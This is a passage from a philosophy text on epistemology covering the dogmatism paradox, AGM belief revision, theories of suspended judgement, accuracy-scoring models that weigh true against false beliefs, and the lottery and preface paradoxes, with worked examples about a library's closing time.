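Kripke did not think Harman had solved the whole problem. His version of the argument concerns a resolution a person makes in advance. Before Doug speaks, the driver still knows that his car is in the lot, so he also knows that any contrary evidence would make him lose a true belief. It is not obvious why he shouldn't avoid Doug, or take a pill that would stop him from changing his mind.

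On the numbers above, Doug would report a tow about one time in a hundred, and the car would be gone on nine out of ten of those occasions. Resolving to ignore him would make a difference only on those occasions, and it would usually preserve a false belief. In 1967, I. J. Good proved a general result of this kind, that gathering evidence maximises expected value when the cost of gathering it is negligible (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy).

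This answer assumes that the driver can know something while giving it a credence below 1. Salow (2024), in *Fallibility and Dogmatism*, offers a solution that does not need the assumption. He distinguishes two principles for choosing between options:

- Weak dominance: choose an option if you justifiably believe that its outcome would be at least as good as the other's, and that it might be better.
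- Conditional dominance: choose an option if you justifiably believe that its outcome would be better than the other's if the two are not equally good.

The principles differ in the following case, although they look interchangeable. You lift your suitcase, estimate that it weighs about 15 kg, and justifiably believe that it weighs between 12 and 18 kg. You can find out whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg. If it doesn't, you will still believe that it weighs less than 18 kg. If it does, your estimate was so far off that you should no longer be sure that it weighs less than 18 kg.

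Suppose you believe that the suitcase weighs less than 18 kg, and you care only about being right about that. Given your belief, finding out whether it weighs more than 17.5 kg could only make you lose a true belief, so by weak dominance you should refuse to find out. Under conditional dominance, you consider only the situation in which finding out makes a difference, where the suitcase does weigh more than 17.5 kg. If it does, you are not sure that it weighs less than 18 kg, so you have no reason to think you would be better off not knowing. Salow recommends conditional dominance because it still lets beliefs guide decisions without leading to dogmatism.

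If the driver believes that his car is in the lot and that Doug is reliable, he should also believe that Doug will not report a tow, so he has no reason to avoid Doug. More generally, Salow considers a principle he calls Preservation: if a discovery is consistent with everything you are entitled to believe, you may keep all your beliefs after making it. Where Preservation holds, if some evidence would overturn one of your beliefs, you already believe you won't receive it. The suitcase case seems to be an exception to Preservation, but conditional dominance blocks the dogmatic conclusion there.

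Simpson (2024), in *The Dogmatism Puzzle Undone*, rejects step 3 of the original argument instead. In his example, Elena knows from her teacher that she has an exam tomorrow. She also realises that if a trustworthy friend told her the teacher had cancelled it, she could not reasonably dismiss the report. Simpson concludes that she is in no position to know that all evidence against the exam is misleading. This would stop the argument early, but it would also mean that Elena could know one thing, correctly deduce another from it and still not know the second. Simpson accepts this because he thinks that a deduction yields knowledge only if nothing undermines its conclusion. But Elena has only imagined her friend's report. If imagined evidence can undermine her conclusion, his view requires an explanation of why it does not also undermine her knowledge of the exam.

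A bolder response is to accept the conclusion. *Kripke and the dogmatism paradox* (2016) compares the knower to an airport guard who knows that a certain passenger carries nothing dangerous. If the guard's only aim is a safe flight, he doesn't need to screen that passenger. Likewise, someone who knows p and cares only about keeping a true belief about p loses nothing by ignoring the evidence against it. The paper grants that dogmatism is often unwise as a general strategy, since many of our beliefs are false. People who wrongly think they know something would also resolve to ignore contrary evidence, and so would protect their errors.

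Harman's reply does not cover evidence that is too weak to destroy knowledge. Suppose you know that a coin is fair, and it lands heads five times in a row. You still know that it is fair, so you know that the run is misleading, and by step 4 you may disregard it. According to Simpson, Maria Lasonen-Aarnio argues that such evidence should still lower your credence, so anyone who adopts Harman's solution has to give up step 4. There is a good reason to give it up, because weak evidence adds up, and someone who disregarded each run of five heads as misleading would never notice forty heads in a row.

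Scientists face a version of this problem when they discard odd measurements. Robert Millikan and Harvey Fletcher measured the charge of the electron using tiny droplets, and discounted some measurements as too far from the plausible range. When the physicist Gerald Holton read Millikan's notebooks in 1978, he was shocked by how much contrary data Millikan had left out. The philosopher Rachel Fraser thinks that discarding data this way is viciously circular. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes the opposing view, comparing the data to a jigsaw puzzle with stray pieces from another box. Once most of the pieces fit together, it is reasonable to set the strays aside, though this is different from throwing them away, since they may turn out to belong.

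### Revising beliefs step by step

Preservation belongs to the standard theory of belief revision, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985 and which now carries their initials, AGM. The theory represents a person's beliefs as a set K that contains everything that follows from its members. This is an idealisation, given Harman's points about clutter and limited ability. The theory defines three operations on K:

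- Expansion, K + q: add q, with whatever now follows, and remove nothing.
- Contraction, K ÷ p: remove p, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer imply p, and add nothing.
- Revision, K * q: add q, and remove whatever has to go to keep the result consistent.

Rules called postulates limit how a rational person may carry out these operations. The postulate of success requires that q belong to K * q, so a person who revises by q always ends up believing it. The postulate of consistency requires that K * q be consistent unless q is itself a contradiction. Two further postulates together make revision the same as expansion whenever q is consistent with K, which implies Preservation.

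The Levi identity, named after the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

K * q = (K ÷ not-q) + q.

To revise her beliefs by q, a person first gives up not-q, if she believes it, and then adds q. If she added q while still believing not-q, she would believe a contradiction and therefore every other sentence, so her new belief set would be useless.

Take the dark library again, and suppose that Ruth arrives at half past five with three beliefs:

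- A: Today is Friday.
- B: If today is Friday, the library closes at six today.
- C: If the library closes at six today, its lights are on now.

Her three beliefs together imply that the lights are on, but she sees that they are off. By the Levi identity, she must first contract by "the lights are on". No two of the beliefs imply it, so giving up any one is enough. She then adds that the lights are off and draws the consequences.

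| She gives up | She keeps | What she now believes |
|---|---|---|
| A | B and C | The lights are off, the library does not close at six today, and today is not Friday |
| B | A and C | The lights are off, today is Friday, and the library does not close at six today |
| C | A and B | The lights are off, although today is Friday and the library closes at six |

All three results satisfy success and consistency, but so do others. The three questions are whether it is Friday, whether the library closes at six today and whether the lights are on. Their answers can combine in eight ways, and the lights are off in four of these. Ruth can leave open any one or more of these four, which gives 2⁴ − 1 = 15 possible belief sets. The AGM postulates allow all fifteen. In the most cautious, she believes that the lights are off and suspends judgement on the day and the closing time.

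To choose, Ruth needs more than a list of her beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the main insight of such theories is that a person's state of belief includes how she would change her beliefs as well as the beliefs themselves. Gärdenfors and Makinson represent how she would change them by ranking her beliefs by entrenchment, where one belief is more entrenched than another if she would give it up less readily. Logic places some limits on the ranking. For example, if p implies q, then q must be at least as entrenched as p, because nobody can give up q and consistently keep p.

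Suppose Ruth has just checked the date on her phone, so A is her most entrenched belief. C comes next, because she has never known the library to be open with its lights off. B comes last, because she got it from an old leaflet. She can compare the four remaining possibilities by the most entrenched belief each would make false. Only one leaves both A and C true, so she concludes that it is Friday and that the library does not close at six. If she had trusted the leaflet more than her assumption about the lights, she would have kept B and perhaps suspected a power cut.

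The AGM theory does not specify where the ordering comes from. Ruth would be a thorough conservative if she ranked her beliefs by how long she had held them, but in the example she ranks them only by how good her evidence is. The theory therefore works equally well for both sides of the dispute about conservatism.

### Refusing the new information

The postulate of success is far from conservative, because it requires an agent to accept any self-consistent new information and give up old beliefs that conflict with it, however entrenched they are. Suppose the notice on the library door gave the Friday closing time as three in the morning. Ruth would sensibly conclude that it contained a misprint, but if she revised her beliefs by the new closing time, success would require her to accept it.

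In 1997, Makinson proposed a remedy he called screened revision. Ruth has a core of protected beliefs. If a new claim is consistent with the core, she revises by it in the usual way, but without giving up any core belief. If it conflicts with the core, she rejects it and her beliefs stay as they were. In credibility-limited revision, which Sven Ove Hansson and colleagues developed a few years later, Ruth revises by a claim if it belongs to a set of credible claims, and otherwise changes nothing. A weaker postulate, relative success, replaces success. It requires that, after the revision, either she believes the new claim or all her beliefs are the same as before.

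In the simplest of these models, an agent must accept or reject a claim as a whole. If the notice said that the library now closed at five and held every book ever printed, Ruth would have to accept both parts or neither, though she might reasonably believe only the first. Other models let her accept part of a claim.

The problem is more serious when an agent keeps hearing the same claim. Suppose Ruth rejects the three o'clock closing time, and then nine members of staff independently confirm it. If each rejection leaves her exactly as she was, she will reject the ninth report just as she rejected the notice, making the same mistake as the person who throws away every run of five heads.

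Ruth can avoid this by separating what she observes from what she infers. She has just read the notice, so she should accept that it gives three o'clock as the closing time. That is consistent with her belief that the library closes at six, and she can remember what the notice says while rejecting that closing time. After several such reports, she can change her mind about which claims are credible. Success is therefore a plausible rule for what Ruth observes, while being able to refuse new information is more useful for what others tell her. She should not put the six o'clock closing time in a core of beliefs that no evidence can change, because she would then have adopted the resolution that Kripke's argument seemed to justify.

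### Levi's question

Levi raised the harder question of how a person could have a good reason to give up a belief. He held that a person's full beliefs are certain from her point of view, because they determine what she regards as seriously possible. If Ruth fully believes that the library closes at six, she sees no serious possibility that it closes at five. From her point of view, switching to the belief that it closes at five would replace a truth with a falsehood, and even suspending judgement would mean losing true information. It seems that she could never have a good reason to do either.

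Levi agreed that Ruth should never swap one belief for the other in a single step. She must first contract to a position that is neutral between the two closing times, and then inquire. He recognised two kinds of occasion for such a contraction. The first is when her beliefs have become inconsistent. Ruth routinely trusts notices, and this habit may lead her to believe that closing time is five o'clock before she notices the conflict with her belief that it is six. Her beliefs then rule out every possibility, so she can't use them to decide anything until she gives something up. She may give up the old belief, the new one or both, depending on how reliable she takes her sources to be and how much valuable information she would lose. On this view, neither new information nor old beliefs have automatic priority.

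On the other kind of occasion, she learns of a rival theory that she believes is false but that would explain a great deal if it were true. Nothing forces her to give up her belief, but Levi thought that she could suspend judgement to give the rival a fair hearing. Giving up a belief never adds a falsehood to what she believes, so she runs no risk of error, judged by what she now believes. She loses some information, but the rival theory's explanatory promise may make up for the loss.

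If Ruth opens her mind, her inquiry may then lead her to accept the rival, which she is now certain is false. If she can foresee this, a concern for truth seems to give her a reason not to open her mind at all. Levi replied that an inquirer should try to avoid error only in the step she is about to take, judged by the beliefs she has when she takes it. By the time Ruth accepts the rival, she will no longer believe that it is false.

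This makes each step defensible, but it leaves out where the steps lead. Suppose Ruth is certain that a salesman's theory is false, and knows that he will talk her into it if she listens with an open mind. It would be strange to tell her that she has nothing to fear because, by the time she accepts the theory, she will no longer think it false. Levi can say that a theory deserves a hearing only if it looks like a promising explanation, but bad theories can look promising too.

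People who are less than certain of their beliefs have an easier answer. McGrath imagines someone who meets a fish expert at a party. She may be rational to keep each of her beliefs about fish, including the false belief that scrod is a species. She still has good reason to ask the expert questions, because she wants to know more and can expect to correct some mistakes. Levi's agent cannot reason this way, because she sees no serious possibility that any of her full beliefs is mistaken.

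Salow's conditional dominance gives even an agent who is already certain a reason to check. Suppose Ruth is sure that the library closes at six, and she can ask a librarian whose answer will be conclusive. If asking changes her belief, that will be because the library does not close at six, and she will have replaced a false belief with a true one. So she should ask, as long as asking has no downside. The argument is less decisive when the best available evidence would only leave her unsure, as often happens with a rival theory. Salow admits that conditional dominance alone does not then require her to look, and that she also needs some way of judging which attitude is the better choice when she is uncertain.

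## What suspending judgement is and what it costs

Levi advised Ruth to suspend judgement between two closing times until she had looked into the matter. She loses very little by doing so, because a librarian can give her the answer in a minute. Other questions stay open for years, or for ever. Whether she should suspend judgement on those depends on what suspending is and what she gives up by doing it.

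Suppose Ruth asks whether the first book the library ever lent was a novel. The librarian tells her that a fire destroyed the early registers and that nobody is looking into the question. Ruth concludes that there is no way to tell, and stops thinking about it. If a friend asked her a year later, she would say that nobody knows. Ruth seems to have suspended judgement, but on some theories of suspension she has not.

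### Absence of belief, inquiry, or a belief that one cannot tell

The traditional theory requires only that the person lack a belief and have considered the question. Ruth meets both conditions, but so does a man who starts to wonder about the library's first book and forgets about it when his phone rings. He has formed no opinion, not even a neutral one. In *Suspending is Believing*, Raleigh reviews several further conditions that Friedman has rejected. One is that the person deliberately avoids forming a belief, but someone might do that because the question gives her panic attacks. Another is that she has reasons connected with the evidence, but people forget their reasons and remain agnostic.

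Guilielmo, in *Suspended Judgement Rebooted*, thinks a smaller repair is enough. The person must examine the question, and doing so must leave her unable to judge it. This condition excludes the man with the phone, who stopped because he was interrupted. It includes Ruth, and it also fits everyday cases. A pedestrian who sees a car coming and can't tell whether it will stop has suspended judgement, but it is hard to see what stance she has committed to.

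Friedman thinks suspension must be more than this. Weak evidence is a reason not to believe something, but if a person can respond to it just by not believing, it is unclear why she should ever suspend judgement as well. Friedman answers that people suspend judgement in order to inquire. On her view, someone has suspended judgement on a question if and only if she is inquiring into it, in the broad sense that she wants to settle the question and is alert to information that bears on it. She need not be doing anything about it.

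Part of the evidence for this view comes from language. "I know who won the election, but I'm curious about who won" sounds terrible. According to Friedman, this is because being curious about a question already involves suspending judgement on it, which clashes with knowing the answer. The word "suspend" also suggests an intention to resume. Officials suspend a match when they plan to restart it after the rain, and otherwise they cancel it. Finally, suspension sometimes becomes inappropriate exactly when inquiry does. Someone who learns that Thomas Jefferson never owned a Ferrari should stop investigating what colour his Ferrari was and stop suspending judgement about it.

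Ruth's question about the first book is a problem for this theory, because she has stopped inquiring into it. Friedman could reply that Ruth may still be faintly curious, and that this is enough. Friedman sees nothing wrong with wondering how many times Henry VIII ate custard in 1512, even though nobody will ever find out. If Ruth has lost all interest, Friedman would doubt that she still has any attitude to the question, since people rarely keep attitudes to things they don't care about at all. This second reply is less convincing, because people remember plenty of dull facts, and Ruth could likewise keep her view that there is no way to tell.

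Raleigh's own theory can account for Ruth's case. He holds that a person suspends judgement on p when she neither believes nor disbelieves p, and her reason for staying neutral is her belief that she cannot yet tell whether p is true. His main argument is that evidence can make suspending judgement more or less reasonable. Evidence indicates how things are, so it bears directly on attitudes that take a stand on how things are, such as beliefs, but not on hoping or imagining. If suspending judgement involved no belief, it would be a mystery why evidence should make it reasonable.

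Suspending judgement therefore takes some sophistication. A dog that hesitates may be uncertain, but Raleigh doubts that anyone would call it agnostic. The pedestrian is a harder case, since she may be thinking only about the car and not about what she can tell about it. But Raleigh requires only the thought that nothing yet settles the matter, and the pedestrian may have that thought as she waits at the kerb.

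Raleigh uses another of Friedman's arguments to reject the simpler idea that suspending judgement is just having a credence somewhere near 0.5. Someone about to toss ten fair coins can suspend judgement about whether any particular coin will land heads, and also about whether all ten will. Her credence is 0.5 for each coin but only about 0.001 for all ten, so a person can suspend judgement on a proposition while thinking it very unlikely.

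### Several ways of being neutral

Wagner (2024), in *Committing to Indecision*, thinks there are several states of suspended judgement, whereas these theories assume there is only one. For Wagner, someone who has considered a question without making up her mind is undecided. She suspends judgement only when she commits herself to that indecision, and she can do this in different ways.

Wagner's example of agnostic suspension is Agnes, a physicist in her late seventies who has spent decades on the question of what, if anything, happened before the Big Bang. She decides that science will never establish the answer, so she closes the question without answering it, as Ruth does with the first book. Jane, a juror, suspends judgement as a precaution. After the first of four witnesses, she is inclined to think the defendant guilty, but she commits herself to staying undecided until she has heard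 the other three. Luke, a lay judge, learns that the police obtained a recording illegally. He still believes what he heard on it, but he reasons about the verdict as if he were undecided about what it contains. People do something similar when they double-check a fact they already believe.

The example of Agnes shows why mere indecision and agnosticism differ. Suppose she hears that a new theory has convinced a colleague who used to share her doubts. She may reopen the question without yet believing any answer. She has then changed her mind, although her beliefs about what happened before the Big Bang are the same. Wagner also distinguishes two ways Agnes could be at fault. Her evidence might favour one answer, in which case she should not be undecided. Or she might be right to be undecided but wrong to give up looking, because the question matters and she has not tried hard enough.

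McGrath, in *Being Neutral*, draws the lines differently:

- Inquiry is aiming to find out the answer.
- Refraining from judgement is deliberately not making one.
- Suspending judgement is putting it off until later, or until some condition holds.
- Agnosticism is being too unsure to believe either answer.

McGrath separates them by showing that a reason for one need not be a reason for another. Suppose you have spots on your skin that are probably harmless, as similar spots were before, and a definitive test result will arrive in a few days. The coming result is a good reason to put off judgement, but not a reason to be any less confident now. In another of his cases, your only evidence about whether a political leader ordered a prisoner's torture is a document that an official is about to destroy. The document makes it about 50% likely that the leader gave the order. You have a reason to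 be unsure, but no reason to wait, because your evidence will never be better than it is now.

By this division, Ruth is agnostic about the first book. Whether she has also suspended judgement depends on whether she still aims to make up her mind if, say, a copy of the register turns up. This seems right, and it suggests that much of the disagreement is over which of several real states should be called suspended judgement. Friedman describes people who keep a question open, which Agnes no longer does.

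The differences matter less for working out what a person loses by suspending judgement. Apart from special cases such as Luke's, a person who suspends judgement and whose attitudes do not conflict believes neither answer, so she avoids a false belief but also misses a true one.

### Clifford's rule and James's two aims

Philosophers in the nineteenth century famously disputed how bad it is to miss a truth. Pettigrew, in *Jamesian epistemology formalised*, quotes W. K. Clifford's 1877 rule that it is wrong "always, everywhere, and for every one" to believe anything on insufficient evidence. A person who follows this rule will suspend judgement whenever her evidence falls short, and by Clifford's standard she is beyond criticism for doing so.

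William James replied in *The Will to Believe* (1896) that people have two aims, to believe truth and to shun error. Leaving a question open still risks missing the truth. James thought Clifford was too frightened of mistakes, and wrote that "worse things than being duped may happen to a man in this world". He also thought people sometimes get evidence for a claim only if they believe it first. *Dr. Truthlove* (Easwaran 2015) reports that James's examples included religious and social claims, and scientific ideas that nobody would bother to investigate without already believing them.

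Unless a person already knows the answer to a question, she cannot guarantee both that she believes the truth and that she avoids error. Suppose Ruth doesn't know whether the library closes at six. If she believes both that it does (p) and that it doesn't (not-p), she is certain to have a true belief, but also a false one. If she believes neither, she is certain to avoid error, but also to miss the truth. If she believes only one, she may achieve both aims or neither. Any policy for forming beliefs therefore has to trade one aim against the other.

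### Scoring beliefs

Under the truth norm, a person who considers a proposition should believe it if and only if it is true, so believing a falsehood and failing to believe a truth count as one violation each. A scoring model can give these errors different weights. Each true belief earns R points and each false belief loses W points, where R and W are positive. A proposition that the person doesn't believe scores 0, so suspending judgement also scores 0. Her total is the sum of the scores of her beliefs. Pettigrew cites Carl Hempel and Isaac Levi, who wrote about such models in the 1960s, and he and Easwaran have both developed the approach.

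Suppose a person's credence in p is c. If she believes p, she has a chance c of earning R and a chance 1 − c of losing W, so her expected score is

cR − (1 − c)W.

Suspending judgement scores 0 for certain. Believing p therefore has the higher expected score when

cR > (1 − c)W.

Adding cW to both sides gives c(R + W) > W, and so

c > W/(R + W).

If R = 1 and W = 9, the threshold is 0.9. One mistake cancels out nine true beliefs, so forming a belief is worthwhile only if such beliefs are true more than nine times in ten. By the same reasoning, she should believe not-p when her credence in p is below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.9, she does best to suspend judgement.

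The table applies the model to Ruth when she has a credence of 0.7 that the library closes at six, with R fixed at 1.

| W | Credence needed for belief | Expected score of believing p | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Believe p |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.1 | Believe p |
| 4 | 0.8 | −0.5 | Suspend judgement |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2 | Suspend judgement |
| 99 | 0.99 | −29 | Suspend judgement |

Two people with the same evidence and the same credence can therefore differ over whether to believe something if they weigh James's aims differently. In this model, Clifford's phrase "insufficient evidence" means evidence that leaves a person's credence below her threshold. Clifford would presumably choose a large W and James a smaller one. However large W is, the threshold stays below 1, so a person can satisfy Clifford's rule without being certain.

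This argument supports the threshold view, on which belief is rational exactly when rational credence is high enough, and unlike the bare view it explains where the threshold comes from. But it starts from credences, and Easwaran prefers to start from beliefs. He treats beliefs as real and the probabilities as a mathematical tool for summarising their pattern. Suppose some probability function gives every possibility a probability above zero, and a person's beliefs have the highest possible expected score according to that function. Then no other set of beliefs would score at least as well in every possible case and better in some, whether or not she has those probabilities in her head.

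James's aims can affect how a person chooses between options as well as how she scores them. Pettigrew considers a rule that ignores probabilities and uses only an option's best and worst scores. A person gives the best case a weight λ between 0 and 1, which measures her hopefulness, and gives the worst case a weight of 1 − λ. Believing p scores R at best and −W at worst, so its value is λR − (1 − λ)W, and it beats suspending judgement when λ > W/(R + W). This is the same formula as before, with λ in place of credence. A sufficiently hopeful person may then believe p without any evidence for it.

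The rule is more plausible for someone who has no evidence than for Ruth, who has read a notice on the door. The rule's best and worst cases would be the same for her whether her credence were 0.7 or 0.001, and it would be strange for her to ignore the difference between those credences.

### Why believing both is worse than believing neither

The scoring model also provides an argument against contradictory beliefs that does not depend on anyone's credences. The table lists the scores for the four combinations of belief about p and not-p.

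| What Ruth believes | Score if p is true | Score if p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Only p | R | −W |
| Only not-p | −W | R |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Both | R − W | R − W |

If Ruth believes both, exactly one of her beliefs is true, so she scores R − W whatever time the library closes. When W is greater than R, this is less than the 0 she would score by suspending judgement on both. With R = 1 and W = 9, for example, she scores −8. She can work this out without knowing when the library closes. Decision theorists say that one option dominates another when it is better however things turn out, and it seems irrational to choose an option when you know that a particular alternative dominates it. In Easwaran's model, this argument works for every contradictory pair, but not for every larger inconsistent set.

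Daoust (2020), in *Consistency, Obligations, and Accuracy-Dominance Vindications*, allows W and R to be equal when he sets out the argument, but the argument works only if W is greater than R. If they are equal, believing both scores 0, the same as believing neither. If R is greater, believing both is the better option.

Daoust borrows a defence of this assumption from Kevin Dorst. Someone holding a fair coin should believe neither that it will land heads nor that it will land tails. If she cared more about gaining truths than about avoiding errors, she should believe both, since that would guarantee her one true belief and only one false one. The argument may look circular, because it relies on the judgement that she should not believe both, which is what it was supposed to prove. According to Daoust, Steinberger has argued that a person could care only about accuracy and still reject the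 assumption.

The assumption that W is greater than R has a defence that begs fewer questions. Most people think that a credence of 0.6 is too low for belief, and that someone with that credence should suspend judgement. If they are right, the threshold for belief, W/(R + W), must be above 0.5, which is true only if W is greater than R. So anyone who thinks that belief requires more than slightly favourable odds is already committed to the assumption. The argument against believing both p and not-p therefore relies both on accuracy and on the view that people should sometimes suspend judgement on a proposition they think more likely than not.

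Dantas, in *Epistemic Sanity*, prefers a measure that penalises contradictory pairs without weighting errors more heavily. If a person has t true beliefs and f false ones, her score is

(t − f)/(t + f + c),

where c is a positive constant. Let c be 1. Someone with ten true beliefs and two false ones scores 8/13, or about 0.62. If she adds a contradictory pair, she has eleven true beliefs and three false ones, and her score falls to 8/15, or about 0.53. Dantas chose the formula partly because people have limited memories, so that each further belief brings a smaller gain. But it condemns the pair only if she has more true beliefs than false ones. If she had two true beliefs and ten false ones, the pair would raise her score from −8/13 to −8/15.

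Even if the original argument succeeds, Daoust thinks it proves less than its defenders suppose. It gives Ruth a reason not to believe both p and not-p, but not a reason to adopt every consistent alternative. In his comparison, a good reason not to drink gin is not a reason to drink petrol instead. Suppose the library does close at six, and Ruth restores consistency by giving up her true belief and keeping the false one. With R = 1 and W = 9, her score drops from −8 to −9.

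This lets Daoust reconcile the argument with Kolodny's view that there is no reason to be consistent as such. There is no reason to hold a consistent set of false or unsupported beliefs, even though there is always a reason against holding a contradictory pair. One could object that the consistent options form a single group, so a reason against inconsistency is a reason to choose something from that group. Daoust replies that grouping them hides the differences Kolodny cares about, since some consistent options are much worse than others.

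The argument also does not show that Ruth should end up believing neither proposition. Suspending judgement is the only option in the table that beats believing both in every case, but if her evidence strongly supports p, believing p alone has a higher expected score than suspending judgement or believing both.

### What the score leaves out

In the model, suspending judgement scores 0 whatever the question and whatever happens next. This simplifies calculation but leaves out much of what a person gains or loses by keeping a question open.

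The most practical loss is guidance for action. Ruth has a library book to return on Friday, even if she hasn't made up her mind about when the library closes. If she believed that it closed at six, she could plan her afternoon around that. Without such a belief, she can still weigh the possible closing times by her credences, but this takes more effort.

Ruth can also act as if the library closed at five, which will get her there in time in either case. Flamini (2024), in *An Account of Suspended Judgment as Suspended Acceptance*, calls this "acceptance", a term taken from the philosopher Jonathan Cohen. To accept a proposition is to choose to rely on it as a premise for some purpose, even without believing it. A lawyer with no opinion about whether her client is guilty can accept that he is innocent for the purpose of defending him. Acceptance reduces the disadvantages of suspending judgement,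 but it works better in some cases than in others. Ruth can plan for five o'clock because arriving early does no harm, but a patient who must choose between two treatments, each harmful if the other diagnosis is correct, has no such safe premise.

A person who suspends judgement may also lack premises for further inquiry. Dantas measures a person's "alethic potential", the extra accuracy she can expect to gain from further reasoning and investigation, given her present beliefs, skills and surroundings. If Ruth is trying to find out who gave the library its old atlas and believes that the donor was a sea captain, she has a reason to search the port's records. If she suspends judgement on the donor's occupation, she may not know where to begin. Even a false belief can help, since the records might mention the real donor, a merchant. The scoring model would count only the loss of W for the false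 belief.

Leaving a premise out can also be useful. Flamini describes a detective who is convinced that a politician committed a murder, largely because she hates him. She knows her investigation should be impartial, so she relies on neither his guilt nor his innocence when deciding what to look into. Flamini calls this suspended acceptance. The detective goes on to discover that the politician's wife was the killer. Like Luke's attitude to the recording, suspended acceptance lets a person keep a belief without letting it influence her inquiry. It gives the detective some of the benefits of suspending judgement, although her belief in the politician's guilt would still count as an error in the model.

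Suspending judgement can also be a fault. Simion (2024), in *Permissible Suspension and Evidence Resistance*, considers someone who believes that climate change isn't happening. When all the experts tell him that it is, he refuses to believe them because of his politics, and merely suspends judgement. He has given up a false belief, which raises his score, but he has still responded badly to the evidence.

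Simion uses the case against a simple theory on which a belief is permissible only if it amounts to knowledge, and a person may suspend judgement whenever she does not know. Knowledge requires belief, so the man, who refuses to believe that climate change is happening, does not know that it is. The theory therefore permits him to suspend judgement, and even requires him to, because he refuses to believe. On this theory, anyone could make suspending judgement permissible just by doing it.

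Another of her cases involves Gabriel, a scientist who has run two experiments. One strongly supports a hypothesis and the other strongly supports its negation, so he reasonably suspends judgement. A colleague, Dana, then finds a serious flaw in the second experiment. Gabriel ignores her because he doesn't trust women's testimony. He was justified in suspending judgement before Dana spoke, but he no longer is. Suspended judgement can therefore lose its justification through new information, just as a belief can.

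Ernest Sosa's theory holds that a person properly suspends judgement if she does so because she lacks the competence to answer the question well. Simion objects that this seems to excuse Gabriel, since his sexism makes him incompetent to learn from Dana. She concludes that a theory of suspension must also consider which abilities a person ought to have and which questions she ought to take up. A hunter who never tries an easy shot, for example, is a bad hunter even though she never misses. On Simion's own view, whether suspension is proper depends on what the person is in a position to know, so not listening to Dana does not excuse Gabriel.

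The scoring model captures this fault only in part. Suppose Gabriel's credence would rise to 0.95 if he listened to Dana. With R = 1 and W = 9, believing the hypothesis would have an expected score of 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5, and suspending judgement would be the worse choice. But he does not listen, so his credence stays at 0.5, and the expected score of believing is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4. He is therefore right to suspend judgement, given his own credence. His suspension counts as a mistake in the model only if we use the credence his evidence supports instead of the one he has, and the model does not include a way to work out what his evidence supports.

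Jane, the juror, also holds back despite having evidence for an answer, but she expects to hear more and wants to weigh it fairly, whereas Gabriel refuses to listen to a source that could settle the matter. Wagner adds that Jane should abandon her plan to stay undecided if she comes across very strong evidence before the last witness speaks, since guarding against hasty judgement does not justify ignoring evidence that arrives early.

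### The sceptic's safe course

A sceptic may accept all this and still say that suspension is the safest policy. Simion quotes Timothy Williamson's observation that a Pyrrhonist, a follower of the ancient sceptics, might hope to obey many rules about belief by believing nothing. Such a person has no false beliefs, no beliefs that her evidence makes improbable and no inconsistent beliefs. In the scoring model she always scores 0, while anyone who believes something risks a negative score. The ancient sceptics also claimed that suspending judgement brought them peace of mind. As Dantas retells their story, they were troubled by conflicting appearances and set out to discover the truth, but they kept finding opposing views of equal weight, so they suspended judgement and found that their trouble eased.

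Some theories of suspension imply that nobody could suspend judgement on everything and have no beliefs. If Raleigh is right, suspending judgement always involves believing that one cannot yet tell. A sceptic who accepts Guilielmo's theory avoids this problem, because she only has to examine each question and find that she cannot judge.

The policy is safe only in the sense that it has the best worst case. By that standard, Ruth should suspend judgement about whether the library exists, because she could in principle lose W by believing that it does. But if her credence is 0.999, believing has a clearly higher expected score than suspending judgement, even when W is 9.

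Dantas argues that suspending judgement on every question would benefit a person only if she took herself to be an anti-expert, someone who is wrong more often than right, about every question she considers. But then she could do better by reversing all her beliefs. Suppose she expects to be right about only 30 of 100 yes-or-no questions. If she reverses her beliefs, she can expect to be right about the other 70. On Dantas's measure, with c = 1, this gives her a score of about (70 − 30)/101, or 0.4, while suspending judgement on all of them gives her 0.

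This reply is weaker if errors count for more. With R = 1 and W = 9, the reversed beliefs would score 70 − 270 = −200 in total, and she would do better to suspend judgement on every question. In general, a sceptic who sets W at 9 is right to believe nothing as long as her credence in each answer stays between 0.1 and 0.9, even if she is not an anti-expert.

However, hardly anyone is in that position about everything. Ruth's credence that the library has a door is far above 0.9, and so are her credences in many other ordinary claims. To defend suspending judgement on all of them, the sceptic would have to make W enormous or show that Ruth's evidence is much worse than it seems. Either would need a separate argument, so the sceptic can no longer recommend suspending judgement just because it is safe.

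Friedman quotes the ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who wrote that some philosophers think they have found the truth and others say that nobody can grasp it, while "the Sceptics are still investigating". But someone investigating a question must be willing to believe an answer if the evidence becomes strong enough, and a policy of never believing anything rules that out.

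## Probable beliefs that cannot all be true

Someone who rejects the sceptic's policy will believe many things she could be wrong about. If she believes whatever is likely enough, she can end up with a large set of beliefs that cannot all be true, even if she judges all her evidence correctly. Philosophers usually discuss this problem through two cases from the 1960s, one about a lottery and one about the preface to a book.

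### The lottery and the preface

The philosopher Henry Kyburg introduced the lottery case in 1961. Suppose Ruth knows that a fair lottery has 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, which the organisers have drawn but not announced. Her credence that ticket 1 has lost is 0.999, and she has the same credence for every other ticket. If 0.999 is high enough for belief, she should believe of each ticket that it has lost. She also believes that one of them has won, so her 1,001 beliefs cannot all be true. Raising the threshold does not help unless it reaches 1. Kyburg explains in *Probabilistic Acceptance* (1997) that, for any threshold 1 − ε, a lottery with 1/ε tickets (rounded up) creates the same conflict.

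David Makinson published the preface case in 1965. An author has checked every claim in her book and believes each one. She also knows that earlier books on the subject all turned out to contain mistakes, so she writes in the preface that hers surely does too. Suppose the book makes 300 claims, her credence in each is 0.99, and the claims are probabilistically independent, meaning that the truth of some does not affect the probability of the others. The probability that all of them are true is then

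0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

Her credence that the book contains a mistake is therefore about 0.95. With a threshold of 0.9, she believes each of the 300 claims and also believes that at least one of them is false. If the threshold were 0.99 and her credence in each claim 0.995, the same would happen in a book of 919 claims.

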